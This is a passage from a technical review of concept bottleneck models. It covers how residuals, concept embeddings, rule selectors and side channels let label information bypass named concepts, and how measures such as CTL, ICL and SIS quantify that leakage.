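Suppose the embedding has one entry, a, for dark wings and another, b, for a hooked beak, and the best score for species 1 is 3a + 3b. The vocabulary has only "dark wings", and a penalty on large weights keeps g at 2a. The residual then learns a + 3b, which includes the beak term, as intended, but also a third of the weight on dark wings.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that in their tests the residual noticeably changed predictions only when the concept model was wrong, and had little effect on confident predictions. They also warn that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

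Correcting a concept changes g(c) but not the residual r(e), so the class scores move by the same amount with or without the residual, though from a different starting point. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a separate test of this design on several datasets where the plain version responded poorly to corrections. The residual slightly improved average performance but did not significantly change how steeply accuracy rose as people corrected more concepts.

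### Two vectors for every concept

Concept embedding models put the channel inside the concepts. For each concept, the model of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues computes two vectors from the photograph, v⁺ for the case that the concept is present and v⁻ for the case that it is absent. A scoring function reads both and gives the probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives the mixture

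v = p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

for every concept. Training is joint, with the concept loss applied to p. A person who corrects a concept sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. To prepare the model for this, the researchers replace each p with its true value a quarter of the time during training, a technique they call RandInt.

Both vectors are computed from the photograph and can hold more information than the concept. In the four-species example, the first entry of v⁺ might be 5 for both dark-winged species, and if p depends only on this entry, it can be 0.993 for both. The second entry could be 1 for a hooked beak and −1 for a straight one. This second entry doesn't affect the concept loss, whereas the leaky scores in the previous section had to be less confident to carry the signal. Setting p to 1 doesn't remove the signal, because v⁺ still contains the beak entry.

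Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues see this extra capacity as an advantage over unlabelled units, because every vector belongs to a concept and takes part in predicting it. Their models responded much better to corrections than the hybrid did. The models also withstood a few wrong corrections, which the researchers attribute to label information in the vectors for the wrong state.

Parisini and colleagues measured how much label information the vectors contain. They estimated the mutual information between each mixed vector and the label, divided it by the label's entropy and averaged over the concepts. Models with more label information in their vectors had higher label accuracy, but concept accuracy showed no such relation. They conclude that this information, rather than the state of the concepts, drives the models' accuracy. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because any accurate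 label predictor needs inputs that contain information about the label, and true concepts contain some too. They could not subtract the true concepts' share because mutual information estimates have different biases for long vectors and single numbers. Stronger evidence is that models trained on CUB kept essentially the same accuracy with up to 90% of the concepts removed.

Putting more weight on the concept loss reduced leakage in the probabilities, as in ordinary bottleneck models, but each concept's vector then held more information about the other concepts. Parisini and colleagues call this interconcept leakage. They found no setting that both improved concept learning and reduced interconcept leakage.

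They also identified a side effect of training with corrections, called alignment leakage. When RandInt sets a concept to its true value, the label predictor sees only the matching vector: v⁺ if the concept is present and v⁻ if it is absent. The label loss then trains only that vector, so it can come to hold more information about the label. Suppose the model mistakes a dark-winged bird for a pale-winged one and a person corrects it. The correction selects v⁺, which may identify the species much better than v⁻ does. Accuracy rises partly because the wing color is now correct and partly because v⁺ contains more information about this particular bird.

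Parisini and colleagues measure alignment leakage by subtracting the label information in the non-matching vectors from that in the matching ones, separately for v⁺ and v⁻, and adding the two differences. The score can range from −2 to 2, and zero means no alignment leakage. It was clearly different from zero on CUB and one artificial dataset, especially when the concept loss had a high weight and RandInt was frequent. The effect did not appear on three other datasets, so this kind of training can cause alignment leakage but does not always do so.

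### Channels that choose a rule or set the weights

In some designs, the channel determines how the model uses the concepts and adds no features. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024), the model learns a small set of logical rules for each label. Each rule lists which concepts must be present, which must be absent and which are irrelevant. For each photograph, a neural network selects a rule, and the model applies it to the predicted concepts. Training fits the concepts, the rules and the selector together.

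People can read the rules, and software can check them, before anyone uses the model. If every rule for "apple" requires that "blue" be absent, the model can't classify an object as an apple if it predicts "blue", whichever rule the selector picks. How much the rulebook limits the channel depends on how strict its rules are.

Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough to remove any limit that the concepts place on accuracy. With "dark wings" as the only concept, the rules for species 1 could be "always yes", "yes if the wings are dark" and "yes if the wings are pale". For a bird of species 1, the selector picks the first rule. For any other bird, it picks the third rule if the wings are dark and the second if they are pale, so the answer is "no". The model is right for all four species because the selector has already decided the answer from the photograph. The user sees a valid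 rule applied to accurate concepts, but that rule doesn't explain why the answer is right. To discourage this, Debot and colleagues train the model to prefer rules that resemble the concepts typically present when it selects them. This works only for positive answers, since a rule that matches the bird cannot give a "no".

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that builds a new rule for each input. The model uses a vector for each concept to decide whether the concept matters and whether it should be present or absent. In the paper's example, an object is soft, yellow and not round. The model marks softness as irrelevant and produces the rule "banana if yellow and not round", which is true for this object. It evaluates the rule using only the concepts' truth values, so the vectors don't enter the final calculation directly.

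Debot and Marra argue that the prediction can still be opaque. If five concepts are all present, a rule that requires all five gives "yes", but so does a rule that requires only two of them, or none. A person can therefore check that the rule holds without knowing why the network produced it instead of another.

Weights can play the same role as rules. In Sawada and Nakamura's model, a network computes the weight of every concept, named or unnamed, separately for each photograph, so "dark wings" could count in favour of species 1 in one photograph and against it in another. An additional loss keeps the weights from changing abruptly between similar photographs, so the model behaves roughly like an ordinary weighted sum across them. This makes the weights more stable but does not give them an agreed meaning.

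The later rule-based model in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) predicts a few concepts directly and derives the others from them by rules. An unnamed vector helps to choose each rule, so this side channel can influence which concepts the user sees as well as the label. The choice also depends on the concepts that feed into the rule, so correcting one of them can change which rule is chosen.

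### How the designs differ in use

Debot and Marra's method of replacing z with a fixed value or distribution works for all these designs, but only some have a simpler built-in way to turn off the side channel.

| Design | Switching the channel off | Are the concepts fitted first? | Effect of a correction on the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra units | Fixed values for the units | No | None |
| Unnamed 0-or-1 concepts | Small network estimates them from the named concepts | No, but the label predictor learns from true concepts | None while the channel is on |
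| Residual fitted afterwards | Drop the residual | Yes, then frozen | None |
| Two vectors per concept | Fixed vectors for every photograph | No | Selects one of two vectors, both computed from the photograph |
| Rule chosen from a rulebook | Apply all the rules at once | No | None; the same rule runs on the corrected concept |

Applying all the rules in the rulebook at once gives "yes" if any rule gives "yes". A rulebook that contains an "always yes" rule then gives "yes" for every input, which exposes a selector that was making the decisions itself.

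In most of these designs, z keeps its old value after a correction, even if it encodes the same mistake. If the model took a dark-winged bird for a pale one, the extra units may still describe a pale-winged species. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by treating the concept scores and the residual units as parts of one joint Gaussian distribution. For each photograph, the model predicts an average for every score and the covariances between them, which describe how they vary together. When a person corrects a concept, the model updates the residual accordingly. With one concept and one residual unit, the new average of the residual is

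old average + (covariance / variance of the concept score) × (corrected score − predicted score).

Suppose the model gives "dark wings" a score of −1, and the correction raises it to 3. If the score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with a residual unit, the unit's average rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.9. At these averages, the unit's probability of being on rises from 62% to 95%. If the covariance is zero, the unit's average stays at 0.5.

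This link alone did not keep corrections effective. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, a model with 20 residual units responded to corrections, but with 500 units its accuracy hardly changed however many concepts Marcou and colleagues corrected. The larger model became responsive only when they added a loss that penalized wrong labels predicted after all concepts had been corrected. They point out that a concept and a residual unit can rise and fall together across photographs while the model predicts almost no covariance between them for any single photograph. The residual then repeats information about the concept, but correcting the concept barely changes the residual.

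## Measuring how much of a prediction comes from outside the concepts

Accuracy does not show whether a model uses leakage, a side channel, or neither. In the four-species example with "dark wings" as the only concept, one model can identify every bird by encoding beak shape in its wing score, and another can do so with a beak detector on a side channel. Researchers distinguish these cases by estimating how much information about the label a part of the model contains, or by removing that part and counting how many predictions change.

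### Excess information in a concept score

Parisini and colleagues compare what a predicted concept reveals about the label with what its true value would reveal. For concept i, with predicted score ĉᵢ and true value cᵢ, the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)),

and the model's score is the average over all its concepts. Dividing by the label's entropy turns bits into a share of all there is to know about the label.

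For the four species, the label has an entropy of 2 bits, and the true value of "dark wings" gives 1 of them. A leaky score with a different value for each species, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, gives both bits, so CTL is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. Values of 0.999, 0.997, 0.003 and 0.001 also give 0.5, because mutual information depends on whether the values differ, not on how far apart they are. With noise from real photographs, the values closest together would become hard to tell apart first.

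The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts. It measures how much more information two predicted concepts share than their true values do. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives it as

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) × H(ĉⱼ))).

Parisini and colleagues normalise the difference in another way, so ICL figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

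Suppose the vocabulary also includes "hooked beak", which the model scores faithfully, while the wing score still has four values. Wing colour and beak shape are independent across the four species, so the true concepts share no information. The predicted concepts share 1 bit, because the wing score also reveals the beak shape. By the formula above, ICL is 1 / √(2 × 1), or about 0.71. CTL is 0.25, the average of 0.5 for the wing score and 0 for the beak score. This vocabulary is complete, so the model could predict the species without leakage. But a person who corrects the wing score may still alter the information it carries about the beak.

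### What remains once the true concepts are known

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the label information in the soft concepts that is missing from the hard ones:

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c).

Here c and ĉ stand for all the concepts together. If "dark wings" is the only concept, its true value leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. The leaky score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit. If the vocabulary also includes "hooked beak", the leakage is 0 because the true concepts already identify the species. Unlike ICL, this measure therefore leaves out information that moves from one named concept to another.

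For a single concept, an identity connects this conditional leakage to CTL:

I(ĉ;y) − I(c;y) = I(y;ĉ|c) − I(y;c|ĉ).

The left side is CTL before normalisation. The last term is label information that the true concept has and the predicted one lacks, for example because some predictions are wrong. CTL is therefore a net figure in which errors can cancel out leakage. Suppose the "dark wings" score follows the beak instead, with 1 for hooked and 0 for straight. The score gives 1 bit of information about the species, as much as the true concept would, so CTL is 0. Conditional leakage is 1 bit, because the true wing colour and this score together identify the species. A concept accuracy of 50% would reveal such an extreme case, but milder errors could hide some leakage unnoticed.

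CTL can also miss a signal that a model spreads over several scores. Suppose a model shifts two concept scores slightly up or down, in the same direction for hooked beaks and in opposite directions for straight ones. The direction of one shift depends on something irrelevant, such as the brightness of the background. Neither shift alone reveals the beak's shape, but the two together do. Conditional leakage includes this signal if it is estimated from all the scores at once. A weighted sum of the scores could not decode the signal, so the problem mainly affects models whose label predictor is a neural network.

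Estimating conditional leakage from many continuous scores is hard, so Ragkousis and Parbhoo approximate it with decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples through a series of questions, each of which splits a group in two. They first train a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts, with a minimum size for each final group. They then try to split each final group again, this time using the predicted probabilities of the concepts that led to it. All the examples in a group have the same true values for those concepts, so any useful split must draw on additional information in the probabilities. The minimum group size stays the same, which ensures that new splits do not arise just from a looser limit. The leakage from splitting a group s into s₁ and s₂ is approximately

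H(y in s) − [share in s₁ × H(y in s₁) + share in s₂ × H(y in s₂)].

This method was tested on images of the handwritten digits 6, 8 and 9, with concepts for length, thickness and width. The first tree had 15 final groups. With a sequentially trained model, the probabilities could split only three of them further. In one group, splitting on the probability of "large length" gave 0.230 bits of information and raised accuracy from 44.9% to 57.7%. With a jointly trained model, the method found leakage in six groups. Splitting the same group then gave 0.968 bits, close to the 1-bit maximum for a two-way split, and raised accuracy to 80.7%.

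The method also shows which examples the leakage affects. In a test with 45 of CUB's 112 bird concepts, the true concept values could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, but the predicted probability of a solid breast pattern could. That probability was below 70% for red-bellied woodpeckers and higher for red-headed ones.

### How well the leakage scores hold up

Many earlier studies used the oracle impurity score (OIS) and the niche impurity score (NIS). OIS compares how accurately each concept's representation predicts the other concepts with how accurately the concept's true value predicts them. NIS measures how well one can predict a concept from the representations of concepts that have little to do with it. Parisini and colleagues found both scores unreliable because they are above zero even for hard models, which serve as the leakage-free reference, and have high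 variance. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses them and reports the lowest OIS and NIS for its own training method, even with a large share of the concepts removed. Small differences in either score are therefore weak evidence of a difference in leakage.

Parisini and colleagues tested CTL and ICL by comparing the scores with how models responded to interventions. They report that the two scores strongly predict these responses, and do so better than earlier measures. They also found pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy but different leakage, so accuracy cannot replace a leakage score. Some researchers do not accept failed interventions as the right test.

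Like CTL and ICL, the method in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, by Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, uses information theory to estimate what concept embeddings encode beyond the named concepts. Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead measure how much irrelevant concepts contribute to a decision, which suits cases such as the tree-shaped model that recognised bowling partly by the markings on billiard balls.

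### Completeness describes the vocabulary, not the model

Havasi and colleagues estimate their completeness score, I(y;c) / I(y;c,x), from a model with a side channel z:

(H(y) + E[log E₁ p(y|c,z)]) / (H(y) + E[log E₂ p(y|c,z)]).

E is the average over the data. E₁ averages over values of z that a small network estimates from the concepts alone, and E₂ over values that the model computes from the photograph. In the four-species example, the model without access to the beak gives the right species a probability of 1/2, so the numerator is 2 + log₂(1/2) = 1. With the beak detector, the probability is 1 and the denominator is 2, so completeness is 0.5.

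This calculation needs hard concepts. If a researcher used the leaky wing scores for c, the numerator would also be 2 and the vocabulary would appear complete.

A model can have a high completeness score without using its concepts. Debot and Marra give the example of a label predictor whose weights are all zero except the one on a side-channel unit. If the concepts contain all the information needed for the task, the small network can compute the unit's value from them, so completeness is 1. But the concepts have no influence on the prediction when the model runs normally.

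### Comparing predictions with the channel on and off

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) of Debot and Marra measures use directly. It compares each normal prediction, y, with the prediction ȳ that the model makes after they replace z with a value or distribution that is the same for every photograph:

SIS = share of inputs for which y = ȳ.

In the four-species model with a beak detector on the side channel, the wings still narrow the choice to two species when the channel is off. If the model then always chooses species 1 for dark wings and species 3 for pale ones, its prediction stays the same for half the birds, so SIS is 50%.

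SIS can be above 0 even when a model ignores its concepts. If the channel encodes the species and the label predictor uses nothing else, switching the channel off produces the same answer for every bird. One bird in four already had that answer, so SIS is 25%. If 90% of the photographs have the same label and the model predicts that label when the channel is off, SIS is 90% even though the concepts have no effect on its predictions. It is therefore useful to compare SIS with the score that a constant prediction would get.

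SIS also compares final labels, not probabilities. The score can fall if a channel raises the probability of species 1 from 49% to 51%, but an increase from 51% to 99% leaves the score unchanged.

Debot and Marra found low scores for existing models trained only for accuracy, even where the side channel was unnecessary. In one task, a model sees two handwritten digits and predicts their sum. The concepts name the digits, so they determine the sum. Some models had label predictors flexible enough to compute the sum from the concepts, but still relied on their side channels. Training for accuracy alone does not reward a model for avoiding the channel, even when its concepts and label predictor are sufficient.

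A measured SIS also has a sampling error. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the score on n test items differs from the true score by ε or more:

P(|measured − true| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The printed 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for a measured score of 60% on 1,000 items is too narrow. Setting the right side of Hoeffding's inequality to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2000) ≈ 0.043, so the interval is about 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of 2 points would require roughly 4,600 items. Two models that score 60% and 63% on 1,000 items may therefore not differ at all.

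### What the side channel contains

A low SIS does not show whether the channel supplies something new or repeats the concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define two gaps that help to distinguish these cases. The sufficiency discrepancy is

|I(y;x|c) − I(y;z|c)|,

the difference between what the photograph adds to the concepts and what the channel adds to them. It is zero when the channel supplies all the missing information. The localisation discrepancy for concept i is

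|I(y;cᵢ|other true concepts) − I(y;ĉᵢ|z, other predicted concepts)|.

This measure compares how much the true concept adds to the other concepts with how much the predicted concept adds to the other predictions and the side channel. It is large when the channel already contains what the concept should contribute.

If the channel is a beak detector, both discrepancies are zero for the four species. The photograph and the channel each add 1 bit of information about the species to the true wing colour, and a faithful wing score adds 1 bit to the channel. If the channel instead encodes the species as a number from 1 to 4, it still adds 1 bit to the true wing colour, so the sufficiency discrepancy is zero. But the wing score now adds nothing to the channel, so the localisation discrepancy is 1 bit. The discrepancies describe what the channel contains, while SIS describes how much the model's answers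 depend on it. SIS can therefore be 50% in both cases, if the label predictor uses the wings to choose the pair and the channel only to choose within it.

### The four species under each measure

The table shows the main measures for four versions of the model. The concept scores are faithful in every version except the one with the leaky wing score.

| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | CTL | Conditional leakage | SIS |
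|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark wings" only, no leakage | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits | 100% |
| "Dark wings" with the beak hidden in its score | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 100% |
| "Dark wings" with a beak detector on a side channel | 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits | 50% |
| Both concepts, but a side channel alone decides the species | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 bits | 25% |

The same missing bit raises CTL to 0.5 when the wing score carries it and lowers SIS to 50% when the side channel does. Each measure gives a perfect result when the bit takes the other route, so covering both routes requires at least two measures. SIS cannot detect the leaky wing score because switching off the side channel leaves the concept scores unchanged. Debot and Marra keep leakage out of their own tests by converting concept predictions to 0 or 1 and not letting the label loss adjust them.

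### A trained model with almost no leakage

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in trained models on a synthetic benchmark, where the task is to sort cartoon robots into two fictional types. A known rule based on body parts sets the probability of each type, so the researchers can control exactly what the concept vocabulary omits. In one version, the vocabulary has 12 concepts, including six foot shapes that occur in training, but 40% of the test robots have other foot shapes.

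They compared a plain concept bottleneck model with three others: a concept embedding model, a probabilistic model that represents concepts as random variables, and an energy-based model. The energy-based model uses one encoding of the image for both the concepts and the label, and it predicts the label directly from the image until someone intervenes.

Besides CTL and ICL, they used a test in which they intervened on a concept by supplying the model's own prediction, rounded to yes or no, instead of the true value. This never switches a concept between present and absent, so a model that uses only the yes-or-no values should give the same label as before. The last column of the table gives the average change in accuracy on the robots selected for intervention.

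| Model | CTL | ICL | Change with its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The energy-based model has by far the lowest leakage, but only because its label prediction bypasses the concept scores. It would look like the most faithful of the four models if judged by CTL and ICL alone. Intervening makes it predict from its concepts instead of the image, and accuracy then falls by 6 points even though no concept has changed.

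The plain model has the opposite pattern. Its concept probabilities contain some extra label information, but rounding them does not affect accuracy. Its label predictor learned from true yes-or-no values, so it could not learn to use this information. CTL measures the label information in the scores, whether or not the label predictor uses it. The leakage figures come from a single training run, so the ranking of the two models with CTLs near 0.1 could easily change, but the energy-based model's low score follows from its design.

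Supplying a model's own answers does not expose every side channel. In the four-species example, it reduces the leaky model's accuracy from 100% to 50%, because species 1 and 2 both get a wing score of 1. It has no effect on the model with a separate beak detector, because the detector's value stays the same when the wing score changes.

### Separating the two routes on real photographs

On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues test the two routes separately by training additional classifiers, called probes. One probe predicts a model's outputs from its displayed concept scores alone. If it fails, the model probably uses information outside the scores. This probe could not fully reproduce the predictions of concept embedding models, whose vectors contained the missing species information. Another probe predicts the species from the concept scores. An accuracy well above the 37.5% that the per-image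 annotations support suggests that the scores contain additional information.

For the four species, a probe could reproduce every prediction of the leaky model from its wing score, but only half the predictions of the model with the beak detector. These results depend on the quality of the probe, because a weak one may fail to decode information in the scores, making the estimate of the side channel's contribution too high.

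A hard model can have a CTL of zero and still rely on the wrong evidence. In the usual version of CUB, the species determines every concept, so a concept's true value contains I(c;y) = H(c) bits about the species, the most that any yes-or-no value with the same frequency can contain. A hard score that is "yes" equally often cannot exceed this, so CTL is zero even if the network recognises the species from the head and derives the tail concepts from the species. This also weakens the case for using hard models as a leakage-free reference.

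Detecting this problem requires changing the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues covered the body part that a concept describes and found that the concept's score barely changed in concept embedding models. They also cite a study by Jeon and colleagues in which label-free models' concept scores kept 87–90% of their value after the researchers deleted the relevant region of the image.

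## How much must pass outside the concepts to recover accuracy

"How much" can mean the side channel's width (its number of units), the number of bits of information it provides about the label, or the share of the model's predictions that depend on it. In the four-species example with "dark wings" as the only concept, a channel of 500 units might detect only hooked beaks. It would then add 1 bit to what the concept provides, and switching it off would change half the predictions.

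### The least a channel must carry

Suppose a model has correct hard concepts, and a clear photograph is enough to identify the class. Classes with the same concept values form a group, and only the side channel can tell the members of a group apart. If the largest group has m classes, the channel needs at least m distinct values, because with fewer the label predictor would give two of those classes the same answer. This takes log₂ m bits, rounded up if the channel consists of yes-or-no units. Every group can reuse the same values, since the concepts already identify the group. For example, if species 1 and 2 form one group and species 3 and 4 form another, a single beak detector can separate the species in both groups.

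Smaller groups need fewer values, so the average requirement is lower. For L equally likely classes in groups of size m₁, m₂ and so on, it is

I(Y;X|C) = Σ (mᵢ / L) × log₂ mᵢ.

This is also the most that a channel can usefully add to the true concepts. The model computes the channel from the photograph, so the channel cannot add more about the label than the photograph does. Espinosa Zarlenga uses this limit in a proof. Any other label information in the channel repeats what the concepts already provide.

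A channel with too few values restores only part of the accuracy. With k values, the model can get at most k classes right in each group, so its accuracy cannot exceed

Σ min(k, mᵢ) / L.

The accuracy lost does not determine how many bits are needed to recover it. Suppose 200 species form 100 pairs, and the two species in each pair have identical concepts. The concepts alone allow 50% accuracy, and one yes-or-no unit in a side channel recovers the rest. Now suppose instead that 100 species each have a unique set of concepts and the other 100 all have the same set. The concepts alone allow almost the same accuracy, 50.5%, but the side channel needs seven yes-or-no units and must supply 3.3 bits on average.

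Accuracy gives a weak lower bound on how much must pass outside the concepts. A channel with k values can multiply the best accuracy possible from the concepts by at most k, so each yes-or-no unit can at most double it. The rise from 47.6% to 73.3% with 22 bird concepts is less than a doubling, so by this bound a single unit might have been enough, although the model had 500.

Errors in the concept predictions increase the amount of information that must pass outside the concepts. If a four-species model has both concepts but predicts the wing concept wrongly 10% of the time, about 0.47 bits are missing even though the vocabulary is complete. A channel can supply them if it carries the correct wing information where the concept predictor fails.

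### Ten kinds of clothing

In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a test simple enough to compare with this minimum. It uses FashionMNIST, 70,000 small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. The vocabulary has eight broad categories, such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all have the same description, as do sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. The other four classes each have a unique description.

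With six descriptions for ten equally common classes, the concepts allow at most 60% accuracy. The largest groups have three classes each, so the channel needs three values, or 1.58 bits, to tell them apart. Only the 60% of pictures in these groups need the channel, so the average is 0.95 bits per picture, out of 3.32 for the whole label. A channel with only two values would allow 80% accuracy.

In a second version of the test, the researchers completed the vocabulary by adding three concepts for the season in which people wear each item. They trained their own model, which lets each class use only the concepts linked to it, with and without a side channel.

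| Model | Eight concepts | With seasons added |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier given the true concepts | 60.0% | 100% |
| Their model without a side channel | 57.1% | 92.3% |
| Their model with a side channel | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Jointly trained bottleneck, no side channel | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Unrestricted network | 92.7% | 92.7% |

With eight concepts, the channel adds 35.3 points of accuracy and brings the model within 0.3 points of the unrestricted network. The joint bottleneck reaches almost the same accuracy through leakage alone. Once the vocabulary includes the seasons, the channel adds less than 0.1 points. The channel has ten units in both versions, one for each class.

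The seasons do not make the underlying task easier. FashionMNIST has no concept annotations for individual pictures, so each picture gets its season from its class, and a model that predicts the season of a top still has to distinguish T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. The model now uses named units to make this distinction instead of unnamed ones.

Some of the channel's width went unused. The unit for trousers, which the concepts already identify, hardly changed between pictures, while the units for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots varied a lot. Kalampalikis and colleagues also shuffled the channel's values among the test pictures. Accuracy fell by about 35 points, which is about as much as the channel had added. With the seasons included, shuffling still lowered accuracy by about 3 points, so the model relied on the channel slightly more than it needed to.

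### Why width is a poor guide

Eight yes-or-no units can encode any of the 200 species in CUB, and four can encode any of the 16 hospital scores. Havasi and colleagues saw no significant gain beyond 100 units for the birds and 20 for the hospital task, but channels of that size could already carry the entire label, regardless of what the concepts left out. Far fewer units may be needed. If each of the five vital signs adds between 0 and 3 points, which would fit the scale of 0 to 15, a model missing only one vital sign would have at most four possible scores left, which two units could encode.

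If the units can take any real value, one is enough for any number of classes, even when the label predictor is a weighted sum. Number the classes from 1 to L, let the unit's value z be the number of the right class, and give class k the score

2kz − k² = z² − (z − k)².

The left side is a weight of 2k on the unit plus a constant, so a linear layer can compute it. The right side is highest for the class whose number is closest to z. This works if the network computes z accurately enough to separate neighbouring classes. Debot and Marra tried between 64 and 256 real-valued units in their models with extra units, although their face tasks had yes-or-no labels, which need only 1 bit each.

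The channel's width is also easy to misjudge when the channel selects a rule or a label predictor. A network that picks one of M label predictors for each input can pass at most log₂ M bits through its choice. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), which calls these predictors experts, notes that a finite set of them limits how much can bypass the concepts. The clothing task would need three experts. But in the rulebook model of Debot, Giannini and colleagues, the network picks a rule separately for each label. With four species as labels and three rules for each, the network can make 3⁴ = 81 different selections, far more than the four needed to name the species.

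Sawada and Nakamura provide a direct comparison of accuracy and width on CUB, with 112 named units in every model:

| Unnamed units | Species accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1% |
| 16 | 81.7% |
| 144 | 82.3% |

The first 16 unnamed units add 1.6 points of accuracy, and the next 128 add 0.6, which is within the variation between training runs. The models with unnamed units also compute a separate set of weights for each photograph, so even the first gain is not due to width alone. The 112 concepts are complete at the species level, so strictly speaking the gain cannot come from a missing concept. The unnamed units may compensate for wrong concept predictions, or the extra capacity may make training easier.

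A side channel can carry no information. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained a model to detect smiles from seven facial concepts and gave it one side-channel unit. In the model they examined, the unit had the same value for every face.

A model can also carry information that it barely uses. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this by giving a concept embedding model cartoon robots whose foot shapes did not occur in training. A probe trained on the embeddings of these robots recovered the foot shape with 99% accuracy, while a probe trained on robots with familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on the new ones. The embeddings therefore contained the missing concept, but in a form that the label predictor, which was also trained only on familiar feet, could not reliably use. High probe accuracy thus indicates how much information is available, which can be far more than what affects the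 predictions.

### Removing concepts and watching the gap

The most direct way to measure how much a channel contributes is to shrink the concept vocabulary step by step. Havasi and colleagues divided the hospital concepts into five groups, one for each vital sign, and the bird concepts into groups such as wing colour, then trained models with different numbers of groups.

With few groups, hard models without a channel were less accurate than the leaky joint model. Adding a channel closed this gap on both tasks, and switching it off returned accuracy to that of a hard model without one. Even with every concept included, though, the best model predicted the exact hospital score only 48.5% of the time.

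Havasi and colleagues conclude that the channel models exactly the information that the concepts lack and the joint model leaks. The matching accuracies support only the weaker claim that the channel and the leakage make up for a similar loss of accuracy. The two models could rely on different information, and the channel could repeat what the concepts already provide. Switching the channel off would not reveal this repetition, because their method estimates the channel's values from the concepts and so restores anything the concepts imply.

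The completeness score rose to 1 as the vocabulary grew. On birds, it reached 1 before the label predictor reached its highest accuracy when given the true concepts, because some annotated concepts are not visible in the photograph. A side channel of any width cannot replace these concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 curves show the same dependence for leakage. As the number of training concepts on CUB falls, independently trained models lose considerably more accuracy than jointly trained ones, whose concept scores can carry label information. Not all of the gap is due to leakage about missing concepts, since Koh and colleagues' joint model was already 4 points ahead with all 112 concepts. The relevant evidence is how much the gap grows as concepts are removed.

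Sawada and Nakamura kept the total at 112 units and replaced named units with unnamed ones. Their model's accuracy changed only slightly, while that of a plain bottleneck fell sharply as its number of concepts shrank. A related model with 256 unnamed units and no named ones reached 80.9%, compared with 82.3% when 112 of the 256 units were named. On this dataset, a model can therefore get most of its accuracy without named concepts.

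Kalampalikis and colleagues found a similarly flat curve on CUB, where their model kept nearly the same accuracy with up to 55% of the concepts removed. They also measured how the model's reliance on the concepts changed, using a score called concept channel importance (CCI). To calculate it, they average how much the concepts reduce the prediction error on their own and how much they reduce it when the channel is already available, then divide by the total reduction from the concepts and the channel together. CCI is 0.5 for the four-species model with a beak detector, because the wings and the beak contribute 1 bit each, and 0 for a model that ignores its concepts.

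CCI fell as the researchers removed concepts, and it fell faster when they had disabled the whole channel less often during training. When they had disabled it 10% of the time, CCI dropped below 0.5 once they had removed about 40% of the concepts. At 80%, CCI stayed above 0.5 with only about a tenth of the concepts left. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while the model shifts heavily from relying on the concepts to relying on the channel.

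Adding concepts can also lower accuracy. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* reports accuracy on CUB and CIFAR-10 for different shares of the vocabulary. Models with flexible label predictors improved as the number of concepts grew, but two rule-based models became less accurate. Extra concepts cannot reduce the label information in a vocabulary, so the decline must come from how the rule-based models learn or apply their rules. A study that used only rule-based models like these would underestimate the value of a larger vocabulary.

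### What fitted residuals recover

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared their post-hoc models with and without a residual on six tasks. Besides CIFAR and CUB, they used COCO-Stuff, where the model detects 20 kinds of object in everyday scenes, and two skin-image datasets, HAM10000 and ISIC, where it classifies lesions as malignant or benign. The scores are accuracy for CIFAR and CUB, average precision for COCO-Stuff and AUC for the skin images, all on a scale of 0 to 100.

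| Dataset | Concepts | Concepts only | With residual | Original network | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 | 77.7 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 88% |
| COCO-Stuff | 170 | 74.1 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 93% |
| CUB | 112 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 92% |
| HAM10000 | 8 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 94% |
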